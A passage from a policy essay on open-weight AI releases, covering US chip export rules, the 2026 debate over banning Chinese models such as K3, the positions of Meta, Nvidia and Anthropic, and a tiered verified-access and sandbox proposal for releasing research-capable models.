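If instead groups with 64 chips can do AI research that matters, the November rule would not affect them, even in China. It does not cover groups in the US or Europe at all. Checks on large cloud customers would miss a group that rents one server for a few days. The only control left would be the developer's decision whether to publish the weights, and a release cannot be undone.

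Governments could still make open models harder to use. A source at a Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that US lawmakers might make it illegal to download and run Chinese models, according to Singh. Lawmakers could also make American companies liable for hosting them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports Dean Ball's warning that too much legal risk for the big cloud companies would push start-ups to "sketchier providers". Such measures would mainly affect people who obey the law, such as a university group that would lose its model, and would do little to stop a group with dangerous aims.

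Developers could also try to build limits into the weights. CFG describes methods that make safeguards harder to remove and others that erase dangerous knowledge, and calls them all early-stage. These methods look less promising for AI research than for biology. A developer might remove what a model knows about viruses and leave the rest useful, but most customers want the skills that make a model good at AI research, such as writing code and interpreting experiments.

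Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten against campaigning for a ban on open weights now. He expects governments to impose one after the first serious crimes, and thinks that campaigning before then would waste political capital. He makes an exception for disasters that come without a smaller one first. Hacking gives plenty of warning, but a group that quietly improves a model might give none, and a later ban would not delete copies already downloaded. His advice is sound for models that can do AI research only if he is also right that recipients cannot improve on what they download.

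A developer achieves little by withholding a model's weights once others have released an equally good model. K3's weights are already public, so withholding now matters only for models clearly better than K3 at research.

### What Washington did

The Trump administration considered most of these measures in 2026. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Less than a week after K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios raised the possibility of sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the developers,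 according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting.

The technology industry objected at once, and the July letter had 235 signatories by the end of its first week. The administration turned to making American models more competitive. On 4 August the White House told the leading laboratories that open-weight models would be exempt from its new voluntary safety tests, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. By mid-October the government had still not blacklisted the Chinese developers over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases.

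The November rule then tightened control of chips and relaxed control of weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule formally ended a Biden-era rule that controlled exports of some model weights. The administration had already said it would not enforce the Biden-era rule, which did not cover published weights.

A government that believed chips decide who gains would have chosen much the same policy, but that belief probably wasn't the reason for it. The reports give more weight to lobbying and to President Xi's planned visit in September. In January, BIS had also loosened its policy on some chip sales to China, moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

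The exemption from testing is hard to justify on either view. If access to chips determines who gains, the government would want to know how much research labour a release would give foreign states. If small groups also gain a lot, a test before release is the last chance to stop a mistaken release. A voluntary American programme could not have compelled Moonshot to take part, so the exemption matters more for American developers.

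### Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic

Zuckerberg's August essay supports both open weights and chip controls. An article reposted by Jewish World Review quotes him as saying that export controls "have been successful for slowing the progress of foreign labs". Supporting both makes sense if chips decide who gains from released weights, since foreign rivals could then use Meta's models but would struggle to build better ones. It also fits his case for openness, which is mostly about people using AI. His view of distillation fits less well with chip controls. Chan and Ortutay report that he wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", but distillation is one of the main ways laboratories with few chips catch up.

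Meta's position has also had little downside so far. Muse Spark Open scored below K3 on coding, so Chinese laboratories had little reason to want it. If Meta published a model better at AI research than any Chinese one, the laboratories that export controls are supposed to slow down would gain a lot of research labour, and Zuckerberg would have to decide which of the two policies mattered more.

Nvidia supports open weights too, but Jensen Huang, who ran the company when it signed the July letter, argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the US. If chips decide, these two policies together would give a rival state both the labour and the means to use it. They are easier to defend if small groups are the main winners, because chip controls then achieve less. (Nvidia earns money from both policies in either case.)

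The letter does not mention export controls, so it avoids this disagreement and both companies could sign it. Its promise of competition among model developers depends on small groups gaining a lot from released weights. But it also asks for more computing for start-ups and researchers, a request that would be much less important if weights were enough. The text that Microsoft hosts also asks for shared datasets and tools. The letter is consistent with the view that access to chips determines who gains and that governments should hand out more of them.

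Amodei's statement for Anthropic fits that view more closely. He wants chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese open models because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

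Whether a rule against releasing dangerous models covers a research-capable model depends on what counts as dangerous. Amodei lists cyber, biological and alignment risks as the things to test for, but not the ability to do AI research. A model could pass all three tests and still give a second-rank laboratory the equivalent of thousands of extra researchers. Yet Anthropic blocks its own customers from using its best model for some of the work of building large models. If that help is too valuable to sell to competitors, tests before an open release should probably measure it too. Amodei could reply that chip controls deal with the recipients he fears most, which is a good answer if access to chips determines who gains. But if small groups also gain a lot, his tests would miss what they might turn the model into after its release.

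He adds that testing has to be global to work, so China would have to agree. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because it shares the danger. An agreement to limit AI research capability seems much less likely, because each side hopes to get ahead in that area.

### Which tier a research-capable model belongs in

CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Most models would stay open to all. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, who could download it through a verified-access programme like the ones the UK Biobank uses for genetic data. More people could use the model in a sandbox, where they would work with it without getting the raw weights. CFG says a developer should not release a model if it cannot do so safely.

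Public AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds. CFG wants common standards because companies now decide for themselves. It gives two examples from 2025. Meta published its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. OpenAI said it would test a planned open model against its framework, then delayed the release, citing safety concerns. Each framework is voluntary, and one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

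CFG's tiers depend on how much harm a model could do, mainly through cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, not on how many chips a recipient has. A model that could do AI research but had little ability in these areas would therefore probably be open to everyone. Adding AI research to the list of risks would change that, and the right tier would then depend on who gains.

If chips determine who gains, the developer mainly wants to keep the model from a few large rivals while others use it. Verified access does this as long as no copy leaks. Suppose 1,000 groups have the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A large rival also has the most reason to look for a leaked copy. A leak a year later may be tolerable, because by then the rival will probably have a substitute. A developer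 could therefore start with verified access and publish the weights some months later. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, which it withheld at first and published nine months later.

A sandbox suits this case better. Its operator can supply chips along with the model, which would give a university group the input it lacks most, and the group would have no copy of the weights to leak. Interpretability research might suffer unless the sandbox let researchers inspect the model's internals.

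If small groups gain a lot, the choice of release rule depends on what one expects them to do. Someone who hopes for a balance of power would publish the weights for everybody, because a list of approved researchers leaves out the outsiders whom openness is supposed to help. Someone who fears dangerous groups would not accept a 63% chance of a leak within a year, even with a delay, since those groups may have no other way to get such a model. That person would accept only a closely watched sandbox or no release.
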